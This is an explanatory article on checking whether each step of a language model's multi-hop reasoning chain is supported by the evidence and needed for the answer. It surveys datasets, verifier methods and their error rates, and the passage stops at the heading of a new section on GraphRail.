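# Checking each step of a multi-hop reasoning chain: is it supported, and is it needed?

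## What a reasoning hop is and how one can fail

A multi-hop question is one that a reader can answer only by combining facts from more than one place. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical example, "When was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The reader has to find out that the singer is Thom Yorke and then look up his date of birth. Yorke, whom the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity. Other multi-hop questions name two things and ask the reader to compare them, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. Researchers use both types to test whether a language model can combine information, which they can't test with a question that a single sentence answers.

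Each link in such a question is a hop: a fact that the reader must find and join to the others to reach the answer. Researchers count hops in different ways. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (2023) counts the contexts a reader needs, however many inferences the reader draws from them. Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, count one hop per unique document. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, treat each hop as a small question, which may depend on the answer to an earlier one. These counts agree on simple questions but differ when one document supplies two of the facts, which makes one hop if you count documents and two if you count facts.

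Most experiments on checking hops and steps use three datasets:

- HotpotQA has 112,779 questions, nearly all written to need two hops.
- 2WikiMultiHopQA, which *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced, has about 192,000 questions of two or four hops.
- MuSiQue has 24,814 questions of two to four hops.

The model usually receives the question with a set of paragraphs, ten in HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA and twenty in MuSiQue. A few are gold evidence, the passages or sentences that the dataset marks as supporting the hops. The rest are distractors, which look relevant but do not support the answer. HotpotQA's distractors come from a keyword search on the question, so they tend to share its vocabulary.

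### Annotated chains and written chains

The word "chain" has two meanings. One is the annotated chain, the ordered set of hops that a dataset's author attaches to a question. For the MuSiQue question "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?", the chain runs from Giles to Belfast, then to Northern Ireland, then to the pound sterling. MuSiQue gives the chain as smaller questions with their answers, while 2WikiMultiHopQA gives it as triples of an entity, a relation and another entity. HotpotQA marks the supporting sentences but does not break the question into parts.

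*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) defines a written chain as a sequence of claims s₁, …, sₙ, where the model generates each claim conditioned on the ones before it and the last one contains the answer. Each claim is a step, which may carry out a hop, repeat one, or do neither.

A model can write a muddled chain for a good question, and the annotated chain can have gaps too, so a fault in one is not evidence of a fault in the other. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) used a language model to extract facts from the gold passages of all three datasets, then searched for a connected path to the answer. It found no path for 3% to 14% of the questions, depending on the dataset, though the extractor may have caused some of these gaps. A written chain is also only text, so its agreement with its sources doesn't show that it reflects the model's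 internal process. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) points out that researchers use the word "faithful" for both properties.

### A small example

Take an invented question: which country does the architect of the Orrin Lighthouse come from? The model receives four sentences of evidence.

- E1. Clara Venn designed the Orrin Lighthouse.
- E2. The architect Clara Venn comes from Bergen, Norway.
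- E3. The architect Tomas Brill comes from Porto, Portugal.
- E4. The Orrin Lighthouse stands 41 metres tall.

The annotated chain has two hops, from the lighthouse to Venn (E1) and from Venn to Norway (E2). E3 and E4 are distractors. The model answers "Norway", which is right, and writes this chain:

| Step | Does the evidence support it? | Does the answer need it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clara Venn designed the Orrin Lighthouse. | Yes, E1 | Yes, it carries out the first hop |
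| 2. The lighthouse stands 41 metres tall. | Yes, E4 | No, it is true but irrelevant |
| 3. So the lighthouse's architect is Clara Venn. | Yes, it follows from step 1 | No, it repeats step 1 |
| 4. Clara Venn comes from Oslo. | No, E2 gives Bergen | Yes, only this step leads to a country |

A step is **supported** if it follows from the evidence together with the steps before it. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (Chu, Damm and colleagues, 2026) uses the same test and calls a chain locally sound when every substantive step passes. Step 4 fails because the evidence contradicts it. It would also fail if the evidence contained nothing about Venn's origins. Jacovi and colleagues, however, give contradiction and lack of support separate labels, and add a third for partial support.

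The clause about "the steps before it" means that an inference can pass even when it rests on a false step. If Venn comes from Oslo, "Norway" follows, so a check of the last inference alone finds no error. Jacovi and colleagues therefore grade facts and inferences separately. One of their sample chains gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas is bigger. The figure for Texas is false, but the annotators mark the inference as correct because it follows from the figures.

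**Sufficient.** Evidence or steps are sufficient if they are enough to reach the answer. E1 and E2 are sufficient together, but neither is sufficient alone. Steps 1 and 4 are also sufficient, even though step 4 is false, because the answer would follow if both steps were true.

Chu and colleagues had human annotators judge 2,598 model responses on whether every step was supported and whether the chain was sufficient, meaning that it pursued what the question asked and established the model's answer. Both checks are needed because a chain can pass one and fail the other. In 371 responses, the chain established the model's answer despite containing an unsupported step. In 145, every step was supported, but the chain pursued the wrong target or did not establish the model's answer.

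A hop or step is **necessary** if the answer can't be reached without it. Without E1, the evidence includes two architects from two countries, but nothing links either of them to the lighthouse. Without E2, nothing in the evidence mentions Norway.

Whether a step is needed always depends on what else is available, and this is more awkward with written steps than with hops. Steps 1 and 3 both name the architect, so either could be removed if the other stayed. The natural convention is to keep the first statement and count the later one as the repetition. If E1 is still in view, a model could work the fact out again without either step.

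*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) expresses the idea as a probability, following the counterfactual definitions of the causality researcher Judea Pearl. The test replaces a step with a different one and checks whether the reasoning still reaches the right answer. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which a hop can be necessary. Let C be all the text given to the model and W the evidence for one hop. The hop is conceptually necessary if C without W contains no sufficient path to the answer. It is behaviorally necessary for a particular model if that model answers correctly with C but fails with C without W. In the lighthouse example, E2 is conceptually necessary, but it would not be behaviorally necessary for a model that could already state where Venn came from without it.

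A step is **redundant** if it adds nothing the answer needs beyond what the other steps already give. *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that score reasoning steps, defines a redundant step in nearly the same way, as one that can be removed without harming the solution. It treats circular reasoning, in which a chain loops back to an earlier step, as a special case of redundancy. Some papers reserve "redundant" for steps like step 3 and call step 2 "irrelevant", but either can be removed without affecting the answer.

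How much a chain has to spell out is partly a matter of taste. In an example from Lee and Hockenmaier, one set of annotators marked the statement "A part of something is present in that something" as necessary and another did not. Redundant steps need not count as errors. Under the rules of Jacovi and colleagues, a chain can contain an irrelevant step and still be correct.

Support and need are therefore separate questions about a step. Steps 2 and 3 are supported but not needed, so a test for support alone would not flag them. Step 4, which introduces Oslo, is needed but not supported, so a test for need alone would not flag it. A step can also fail both tests. If the model had added that Venn painted the lighthouse red, the claim would have had no support and the answer would not have changed.

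Step 4 is a hop that the model attempted and got wrong. A model can also leave out a hop, for example by writing "the architect is Norwegian" without identifying her, or add extra hops. Yadav and colleagues classify written chains by comparing the number of hops a model makes with the number the question requires and checking whether each hop is correct. They keep a separate category for chains in which the model misreads the question from the start. Extra hops were the most persistent fault among the six models they studied, all from early 2025 or before.

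### Why a right answer does not settle the matter

The lighthouse chain ends in the right answer because Oslo and Bergen happen to be in the same country. Other chains also reach the right answer despite a faulty step, though not always by luck. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that grades reasoning step by step, about half of the chains with an unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. Some of those models corrected themselves partway but left the earlier error in the text. Others used memorized knowledge instead of the supplied context, and that knowledge happened to match the answer key.

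A shortcut reaches the right answer while bypassing at least one intended hop. Tao and colleagues describe three kinds. The simplest is memory, where a model that saw the answer in training can state it regardless of the evidence. A learned association may also skip the middle of the chain. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of how models reason internally, describes work that traced some failures to "shortcut neurons", which link the first entity directly to the last. It also reports that an internal representation of the bridge entity is present when models genuinely reason across multiple hops, but absent when they use shortcuts.

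A shorter path is a route through the evidence that the annotator missed. If a fifth sentence mentioned "the Norwegian who designed the Orrin Lighthouse", a reader would not need to learn Venn's name. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem while designing comparison questions. A reader with only the Iron Maiden article can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", even though it is phrased as a comparison. To answer whether the two bands come from the same country, the reader needs both articles.

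A model that uses a surface cue picks out the answer by its form. Without E3, Norway is the only country in the example's evidence, so a model can answer a "which country" question without knowing who designed anything. Trivedi and colleagues found a real case in HotpotQA, a question about the famous satirical novel by the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The first hop should lead to Kurt Vonnegut, but the supplied paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a model can skip that hop and go straight to the second.

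Adding hops to a question does not stop a model from skipping them, as a short calculation by Trivedi and colleagues shows. Suppose a model gets each hop right with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all k hops right is then at most pᵏ. Suppose it can also answer the last hop without the earlier ones, with probability r. At p = 0.9, working through four hops succeeds at most 66% of the time, so a shortcut with r = 0.7 succeeds more often, and r does not fall as the question gets longer.

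Tao and colleagues found that on five existing benchmarks, most previously correct answers stayed correct after the evidence for a hop was deleted. Even when all the evidence is present, the chain may have little to do with the answer. In the sample that Chu and colleagues annotated, 28 correct answers followed chains that pursued a different target or did not establish the answer given.

### Verifiers and their two kinds of error

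A verifier is the model or program that accepts or rejects a step, a chain or a question. It makes a false acceptance when it accepts something faulty, and a false rejection when it rejects something sound. For example, a verifier that checks support would make a false acceptance if it accepted step 4, and a false rejection if it rejected step 3 because no evidence sentence uses the same words.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, write the two rates as conditional probabilities. The false-acceptance rate is the share of faulty items that the verifier passes, and the false-rejection rate is the share of sound items that it rejects. Because the denominators differ, a single overall error rate doesn't show whether a verifier tends more toward false acceptance or false rejection. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports an extreme case in which models checked answers to questions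 about medical images, and the odds of a verifier's error were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong.

What counts as an error also depends on what the verifier is for. Step 2, the height of the lighthouse, should pass a check for support but fail a check for need. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about programs that compare only the final answer with a key. Such a program passes the whole lighthouse chain because "Norway" matches, which is the right result if the aim is to check answers but a false acceptance if the aim is to check that the reasoning is valid.

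Four kinds of verifier are most common. The first, an entailment model, is a classifier trained to judge whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) uses one to score retrieved paragraphs, with each paragraph as the premise and a statement built from the question as the hypothesis. For step 4, the premise would be E2, the hypothesis would be that Venn comes from Oslo, and a good model would give the pair a low score. The second kind is a language model acting as judge, which follows written instructions and may grade a whole chain, look for the first faulty step, or judge one step at a time.

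Other verifiers compare extracted facts. Kwon and colleagues require each step to correspond to a single triple, such as (Clara Venn, comes from, Oslo), and accept it only if the passages explicitly support both entities and the relation between them. This makes the mismatch with Bergen easy to locate, provided the extraction was right.

The fourth method tests whether a hop is needed, rather than whether it is supported, by deleting the hop's evidence and asking the question again. If a model still answers "Norway" without E2, it did not depend on E2 for the answer. This result does not show whether Venn comes from Oslo.

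## What a hop has to be compared with

An entailment model scores a hypothesis from 0 to 1 by the probability that a premise implies it. In an example from *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025), the premise is that Sarah put on her running shoes and stretched by the sidewalk at sunset, and a model might give 0.85 to "Sarah is going for an evening run". A low score means only that the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. "Sarah lives in Philadelphia" would score low here, but the premise doesn't make it false.

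The choice of premise can decide the result. In the lighthouse example, E2 gives Clara Venn's home as Bergen, Norway, but doesn't mention the lighthouse. E2 alone therefore implies "Clara Venn comes from Norway" but not "the architect of the Orrin Lighthouse comes from Norway", even though the second statement is true and E2 is half of its proof. A verifier that compares E2 alone with the second statement will reject evidence that the answer needs.

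### Scoring one paragraph at a time

Many question-answering systems make this comparison. They retrieve paragraphs, score each one separately against the question, and drop the low scorers before a language model writes the answer. In August 2026, Kumar, an independent researcher, tested whether such scores can separate gold paragraphs from distractors. Kumar took 500 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue and scored every paragraph supplied with them, about 20,000 question-paragraph pairs in total.

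Rules turned each question into a hypothesis that left the answer open, so "Who directed Inception?" became "a person directed Inception". A second version filled in the gold answer, which a real system couldn't do, to show how much a better-worded hypothesis could help. The main entailment model had 184 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. For comparison, Kumar also measured embedding similarity, which converts the question and the paragraph into vectors and measures how closely their directions match. Retrievers already use this score to find paragraphs.

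The results are AUC (area under the curve) values, which give the probability that a randomly chosen gold paragraph scores higher than a randomly chosen distractor. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. AUC doesn't depend on where a system sets its cutoff.

| Dataset | Entailment, answer left open | Entailment, gold answer filled in | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.887 |
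| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.523 | 0.614 | 0.807 |
| MuSiQue | 0.560 | 0.632 | 0.762 |
| SQuAD | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.933 |

SQuAD is a single-hop dataset, in which one paragraph contains everything the reader needs. Kumar's headline comparison is of 0.643, 0.523 and 0.560 with SQuAD's 0.951, but the 0.951 comes from the version with the gold answer filled in, and the like-for-like figure is 0.927. The gap is still very large, and it shows that the same small model performs well when one paragraph is enough.

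One HotpotQA question asks about the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. One gold paragraph is about the film and leads to the actress, Shirley Temple. The other is about Temple and contains the answer. The question names the film but not Temple, because finding her is the first hop, so a score based on the question's wording will tend to favor the film's paragraph over the one with the answer. Across 543 HotpotQA questions with a bridge entity, embedding similarity separated gold paragraphs without the answer from distractors with an AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.796 for gold paragraphs containing the answer. For entailment, the AUCs were 0.695 and 0.605.

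### Other explanations for the low scores

If the problem is that one paragraph isn't sufficient, supplying both should fix it. With the gold answer filled in, ranking single HotpotQA paragraphs gave an AUC of 0.664, while ranking the two gold paragraphs together against other pairs gave 0.881. These tasks differ slightly, so the average entailment scores are a better comparison. A gold paragraph averaged 0.103 alone, 0.127 with a distractor, and 0.540 with the other gold paragraph. Length can't explain the increase, because the gold pairs were the shortest pairs, averaging 148 words against 172 for a gold paragraph with a distractor.

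Comparison questions also test this explanation, because they name both subjects the reader has to look up. On 2WikiMultiHopQA questions where the second subject has to be found through the first hop, embedding similarity had an AUC of 0.979 for gold paragraphs without the answer and 0.708 for those with it. On comparison questions there was almost no gap, with AUCs of 0.976 and 0.974. Entailment stayed weak on comparison questions, with AUCs of 0.493 and 0.695 in the same order. That also fits the explanation, because a comparison needs two paragraphs even when the question names both subjects.

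A different cutoff doesn't help. At 0.10, the lowest Kumar tried, the filter still rejected 84% of the gold paragraphs containing the answer, because nearly all the scores are close to zero.

Model size is harder to rule out. Entailment models with 44 million, 184 million and 435 million parameters scored 0.590, 0.668 and 0.543, but the test used only 200 pairs and a single model family. A frontier model might well do better. It might accept the Temple paragraph because its training data included who played Corliss Archer, which would keep the right paragraph without testing what the paragraph supports. A perfect entailment model would still give that paragraph a low score, since the paragraph alone doesn't imply the statement. Larger models may score differently, but this argument should still apply to them.

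### Testing the hop's own question

Changing the hypothesis fixes this. MuSiQue provides a sub-question for each hop, so Kumar took the sub-question for a later hop in each question, filled in the answers to the earlier hops, and built the hypothesis from the result. For the *Kiss and Tell* question, this would give something like "Shirley Temple held a government position", which the Temple paragraph can imply on its own.

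The AUC for finding the later hop's paragraph rose from 0.546 with hypotheses built from the original questions to 0.840 with hypotheses built from the sub-questions, using the same model and paragraphs. The number of hops also mattered much less with the sub-questions, with AUCs of 0.848, 0.849 and 0.804 for questions of two, three and four hops.

These figures depend on sub-questions and earlier answers that the dataset supplies, but a deployed system would have to produce both. When Kumar had the language model Qwen2.5-7B write the sub-question from the original question alone, the AUC was 0.533, slightly worse than with no decomposition. Also giving the model the top retrieved paragraph raised the AUC to 0.637, about a third of the possible gain. There was no gain when that paragraph was not gold, and nearly all of the gain was on two-hop questions, perhaps because the prompt asked for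 a single follow-up question. Writing the sub-questions one hop at a time might work better, but Kumar has not tried it.

The wording of the hypothesis also matters. An earlier version of the experiment, which turned each sub-question into a sentence of the form "The answer of [question] is something", had an AUC of 0.779 instead of 0.840. Entailment models are trained on pairs of statements about the world, so they perform poorly on statements about a question or a text.

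### What a bad filter costs

Kumar also measured the effect on answers. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered each question from the top five retrieved paragraphs, from those the filter kept, or from the gold paragraphs alone. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the answer key.

| Dataset | No filter | Filtered one paragraph at a time | Gold paragraphs only |
|---|---|---|---|
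| HotpotQA | 47.0% | 33.6% | 55.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 34.0% | 27.8% | 42.2% |
| MuSiQue, two-hop questions | 20.9% | 9.7% | 40.9% |

Filtering made the answers worse on all three datasets. The filter kept an average of 1.2 paragraphs out of five and let through less than half of the gold evidence. On HotpotQA, the loss grew with the size of the model writing the answers. The filter scored 4.6 points below the best practical alternative at 0.5 billion parameters and 19.4 points below it at 3 billion. But on MuSiQue, the loss was largest at 1.5 billion, and the differences at 0.5 billion were within the noise.

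The last column shows that better selection would be worth having, but none of the practical methods Kumar tried was significantly better than keeping all five paragraphs. The sub-question verifier was not among them, so nobody yet knows whether its AUC of 0.840 would lead to better answers. It might not, since scoring paragraphs in pairs reached an AUC of 0.811 but ranked the correct pair first only 44.4% of the time.

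### The right premise for a written step

The same rule applies when a verifier checks steps that a model wrote. The premise should be the evidence plus the hops already established, and the hypothesis should be only the hop being checked. For step 4 of the lighthouse chain, the premise is E1 to E4 together with step 1, and the hypothesis is "Clara Venn comes from Oslo". Kwon and colleagues keep the hypothesis narrow by allowing only one action per step.

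An experiment by You and colleagues shows why the earlier steps included in the premise must already be established. They built chains of symbolic rules, removed one rule that the chain needed, and tried different premises for checking each step. In one example, the rules derive AZ from H3 and C6 from SG, but no rule derives SG from AZ. The chain derives SG from AZ anyway and then derives C6 from SG. If the premise includes every earlier step, the verifier catches the invented rule but gives the next step a perfect score, because it now treats SG as given. If the premise includes only the original rules and facts, the verifier wrongly rejects an earlier step that relied on a previous result.

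ARES, the method proposed by You et al., builds the premise from the original statements and the earlier steps that passed. When the verifier is unsure about an earlier step, ARES includes that step with a probability equal to its score, repeats the process many times and averages the results. In the example, ARES judges every step correctly.

On all the symbolic chains, with GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model, ARES had a macro-F1 of 0.90. Including every earlier step gave 0.49, and including none gave 0.62. F1 combines the share of items given a label that deserve it with the share of items deserving the label that get it. Macro-F1 averages this over the labels, so a verifier can't score well by always choosing the more common one. On PRMBench, whose chains are mathematical solutions, ARES led by much less, at 0.64 against 0.60, and with a smaller model it had no advantage. You and colleagues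 explain that natural chains contain fewer inherited errors and that annotators don't always mark them.

A premise can also contain too much. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) had models pick out the earlier steps that each new step depends on, then judge the step's logic against those alone. On flawed solutions to school mathematics problems, the share of steps with an error of their own that Llama 3.1 70B caught rose from 61% to 75%. For steps that were sound in themselves but rested on an earlier error, the share rose from 12% to 58%. However, the share of correct steps it recognized fell from 97% to 89%. Another model supplied the reference labels, and people checked only a sample of them. The method also made a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, less accurate overall on competition problems.

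Researchers don't agree on how to label a sound inference from a false step. You et al. count it as an error, while Mukherjee et al. label it separately as an "accumulation error". Jacovi et al. leave an inference unlabeled if it follows an incorrect inference. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning verifiers, lets the verifier output anything once an earlier step is faulty. These choices make little difference to a system that discards the whole chain at the first error, but they matter a lot when comparing verifiers' scores for individual steps.

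### How well verifiers agree with people

Even with the right premise, a verifier may label a step differently than a person would. In 2024 Jacovi and colleagues released REVEAL, a set of 4,207 steps from 1,226 answers by three language models that are long out of date. Five people labeled each answer, marking whether each step was relevant to the question and whether it stated a fact, drew an inference or did both. They compared factual steps with up to three retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs, one at a time, and judged inferences against the question and the earlier steps.

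In the part of REVEAL where the annotators mostly agreed, 87.5% of the inferences were correct, but the evidence fully supported only 43.8% of the factual steps. The rest weren't necessarily false. Jacovi and colleagues examined 20 unsupported steps and found that only 8 were factually wrong. For 7 others, the retrieved paragraph was relevant, but confirming the step took more knowledge or reasoning, such as knowing which teams play in Spain's La Liga. In most of the remaining cases, the paragraph was irrelevant. So an "unsupported" label can reflect inadequate evidence as easily as a bad step. Kumar later measured this problem in retrieval.

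The verifiers did better on facts than on inferences, the opposite of the models that wrote the chains. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters scored a macro-F1 of 88.4 out of 100 at deciding whether a paragraph supported a factual step, the best result of any verifier tested, but only 47.3 on inferences. Google's PaLM 2, prompted with instructions and examples, scored 85.9 on facts and 77.6 on inferences. Every model tested classified every step as relevant.

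Judging one step at a time also worked better than judging the whole chain at once. PaLM 2 scored 61.9 when it gave a single verdict on a chain, and 76.4 when a program combined its verdicts on the separate steps.

REVEAL's annotators also disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for inferences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jacovi and colleagues set aside 18% of the answers because each had at least one step on whose label no three of the five annotators agreed. Some apparent verifier errors may therefore be problems with the labels.

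Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for such problems in 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, including REVEAL. They judged 6.7% of the examples mislabeled and 9.1% ambiguous. After they corrected the mislabeled examples and removed the ambiguous ones, the macro-F1 of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4. Part of that rise comes from how they searched, because they re-examined only examples on which at least one of four language models disagreed with the human label. Any mistake that the human annotators and all four models shared stayed in. After the cleanup, MiniCheck, a small model trained specifically for fact-checking, dropped from second place to fifth. It was notably weaker than o1 on claims that required several hops.

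*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) ran GPT-4o-mini, a cheap general model, on 30,400 examples from a collection that overlaps heavily with these benchmarks. Before any cleaning, the model's answers differed from about 21% of the human labels.

*GRACE*, from June 2026, is newer and fits multi-hop questions better. The models that wrote its chains received the evidence along with the question, so annotators could check each step against the same text instead of paragraphs retrieved afterwards. The human-labeled part has 2,044 steps, some of them from answers to MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. Agreement between annotators on whether a step was faithful to the evidence was 0.82. The statistic is different from REVEAL's, and the annotators had a simpler choice between two labels, but the result suggests that people can agree fairly well once the evidence is fixed.

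The annotators marked 44% of the MuSiQue steps and 49% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA steps as unfaithful. Those rates are probably higher than normal, because *GRACE* drew its test chains from cases where three language-model judges disagreed. In the much larger pool those chains came from, all three judges agreed on 79.2% of steps.

### Checking the inference itself

In *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains* (2025), Sadeddine and Suchanek study inferences, where REVEAL's verifiers struggled most. They labeled 5,194 steps from logic problems by hand. Each step lists its premises and a conclusion. A step is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, and grounded if every premise comes from the problem or from an earlier conclusion. Language models wrote some of the chains. Others were correct proofs that the researchers damaged by negating a statement, inserting an irrelevant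 one or deleting a premise. The two researchers agreed on 98.6% of the labels, a much higher rate than in REVEAL, presumably because formal deduction leaves less to interpretation.

The results below are for validity on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in ordinary English, with chains written by Llama 3. Precision is the share of accepted steps that are valid, and recall is the share of valid steps that the verifier accepts. The error rates in the last two columns follow from precision, recall and the overall share of steps that are valid, which is 67%.

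| Verifier | Precision | Recall | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, judging entailment | 0.74 | 0.89 | about 63% | 11% |
| DeBERTa, a small entailment model | 0.77 | 0.62 | about 38% | 38% |
| LINC: Llama 3 translates into formal logic, a theorem prover checks | 0.87 | 0.55 | about 17% | 45% |
| VANESSA: logical rules, with Llama 3 comparing short statements | 0.81 | 0.64 | about 30% | 36% |
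| VANESSA: logical rules and exact text matching | 0.97 | 0.26 | about 2% | 74% |

Llama 3 accepted more than half of the invalid steps, and its precision still reached 0.74 because most of the steps were valid to begin with. The strictest verifier accepted almost no invalid steps, but it rejected three-quarters of the valid ones, often because the wording had changed. The models are small and old, and current ones may do much better, so the trade-off between the two kinds of error is a more useful finding than the scores.

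To check groundedness, Sadeddine and Suchanek compared each premise either with one sentence at a time or with the whole context, and neither approach was consistently better. This is compatible with Kumar's result, because a premise in one of these steps usually restates a single sentence, which is enough to support it.

VANESSA, Sadeddine and Suchanek's own verifier, also accepted a step that concluded Djokovic is a professional tennis player from the premises that all professional tennis players are athletes and that Djokovic is an athlete. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since the premises would also be true if he were a swimmer. Sadeddine and Suchanek think the language model inside the verifier probably drew on information about Djokovic from its training, and so accepted a claim the premises did not support.

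## Verifiers that test each step as a fact, and the failures they miss

A verifier can check a chain while a model is still writing it, so that the model corrects a bad step before building on it. SAFE (Kwon and colleagues) does this for questions that come with their passages. One model writes a small step, and a second model checks it before the first continues.

SAFE allows three kinds of step. An attribution step takes one fact, as a single triple, from one passage and cites the passage, as in "According to passage 2, Clara Venn comes from Bergen." A logical step makes one comparison, calculation or inference from earlier steps without returning to the passages. A final-answer step contains only the answer.

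The verifier gives a faulty step one of ten labels, which fall into four classes.

| Class | Labels |
|---|---|
| Procedural | Overthinking: the earlier steps already give the answer. Off-topic: the step doesn't help with the question. Redundancy: it repeats an earlier step. Inefficiency: it does nothing, for example by announcing a plan. |
| Attribution | Contradictory: a passage says otherwise. Unsupported: no passage contains the fact. Information miss: the step calls a fact missing when a passage has it. Premature attribution: it describes an entity before linking it to the question. |
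| Logical | Logical fallacy: the inference or calculation is invalid. |
| Final answer | Wrong conclusion: the answer does not match what the steps established. |

The verifier runs its checks in a fixed order. A final-answer step gets only the final-answer check. For any other step, the verifier runs the procedural checks first and stops at the first failure, so it checks whether the step is needed before checking whether it is supported. In the lighthouse chain, it should label step 2 (the height) off-topic, step 3 redundant and step 4 (Oslo) contradictory. If the model had added that Venn painted the lighthouse red, the verifier would label that step off-topic and would not check whether a passage supports it.

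This order affects the error counts, because a step that is both redundant and false counts only as redundant. Procedural errors made up 64.1% of those SAFE detected, and Kwon and colleagues conclude that many failures come from badly organized reasoning, not from missing knowledge. They may be right, but the 64.1% could include steps that were also false. They also found 59.0% of errors in the first three steps. Some of that concentration is expected, because every chain has early steps and few have as many as ten.

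### Screening the questions

A verifier trained on broken questions will learn to accept broken chains, so Kwon and colleagues first screened the three datasets with a language model, gpt-oss-120b. The screening has five stages:

1. The model extracts triples from the gold passages.
2. It rereads the passages up to twice more for triples it missed.
3. It merges different names for the same thing, such as "USA" and "United States".
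4. It looks for a set of triples that leads to the gold answer.
5. If it finds none, the pipeline flags the question as unverifiable and removes it.

Some of the flagged questions are clearly defective. One asks where the composer Erich Wolfgang Korngold died, but the passages give only the year. Another confuses the painter Lorenzo Costa the Elder with his grandson. A third gives "Lebanon" as the nationality of a director whom the passage calls Palestinian.

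An earlier version of the paper reports a human check of 150 flagged questions, 50 from each dataset. Only 2% were sound questions flagged by mistake. Of the defective ones, 77% lacked evidence needed for the answer. The wrongly flagged questions were ordinary, such as a comparison of two directors' ages where the passages gave both birth dates, so the pipeline does not seem to discard questions just for being hard.

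That check covers only what the pipeline removed. Chu and colleagues had people screen 1,300 questions from the same three datasets, and their results give an idea of what the pipeline may have let through. Two screeners read each question with all its passages and its gold answer, and a third settled disagreements. They kept a question only if it was well posed and the evidence supported only the gold answer.

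| Dataset | SAFE flagged, training questions | SAFE flagged, validation questions | Human screeners rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2.6% | 3.1% | 16.8% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 4.5% | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| MuSiQue | 10.8% | 14.2% | 57.5% |

The two methods agree on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but on MuSiQue people rejected four times as many questions as SAFE did. The human standard was stricter, since SAFE's path search starts from the gold answer and is unlikely to look for a second possible answer. Ambiguous or badly posed questions account for 155 of the 434 human rejections, but 230 were for missing facts or missing links between facts, which SAFE's pipeline is supposed to find. SAFE probably passes many questions whose evidence has gaps, perhaps because a language model that knows the answer fills them in without flagging them.

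### Training the verifier and running it

Kwon and colleagues built about 3,900 correct chains from the questions that passed. The same gpt-oss-120b then acted as a teacher, replacing one step in a chain with an error of a chosen type and writing a diagnosis and a correction. In one example, the replacement step repeats an earlier finding that the director Carl Boese is from Germany. The training label is "redundancy", and the correction is to compare the two directors' countries.

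Artificial errors differ from the ones models make on their own, so the researchers also looked for patterns in a first verifier's failures and added 848 hard cases to the training set. Adding these cases raised final answer accuracy from 82.7% to 85.6%. The finished set has 11,515 labeled steps from 5,060 questions, and the verifier trained on it is a version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

When the system runs, the verifier reads the question, the passages and the chain so far, then returns a label, a diagnosis and guidance. If the verifier finds an error, the model rewrites the step, up to three times. A chain can have at most ten steps.

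Kwon and colleagues tested SAFE with five models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each dataset. Accuracy was on average 8.8 percentage points higher than with the baselines. One baseline was self-verification, in which the model checks its own steps. It made answers worse than no checking did (average accuracy fell from 76.7% to 75.2% in the earlier version of the paper).

Self-verification failed on a question about the population in 1900 of the second-largest city in Arizona, which is Tucson. The model mistook Phoenix for the second-largest city. When it checked its own reasoning, it accepted the mistake and instructed itself to find the population of Phoenix. The passages didn't contain that figure, so the check produced an instruction to use outside sources, and the answer was wrong.

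The 8.8 points were measured only on questions that gpt-oss-120b could already trace to an answer, because the test questions had all passed the same screening pipeline. Each question also came with all its gold evidence, and MuSiQue questions came with 10 passages instead of the usual 20. In an experiment from the earlier version, adding 5,300 training examples built from flagged questions cut accuracy by 4.0 points. That drop supports the screening, though a test set screened in the same way would favor the verifier trained on screened data.

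The same model also taught the verifier and judged the final answers, so it could have favored answers phrased like its own. Kwon and colleagues checked this with a judge from another model family, Llama 3.3 70B. Under this judge, the five models averaged 73.2% without verification, 69.6% with self-verification and 85.0% with SAFE. SAFE's gain is larger under the second judge, so the choice of judge does not explain it.

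It is less clear that the gain comes from catching errors. Even when a step is correct, the verifier names the next thing to do, so it also works as a planner. It was trained on thousands of questions from these datasets, while the models it guides were not. Under the second judge, the five models scored between 63.8% and 77.0% on their own, and between 84.2% and 85.8% with SAFE. The narrower range with SAFE suggests that much of the reasoning now comes from the verifier.

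### GraphRail: comparing three graphs

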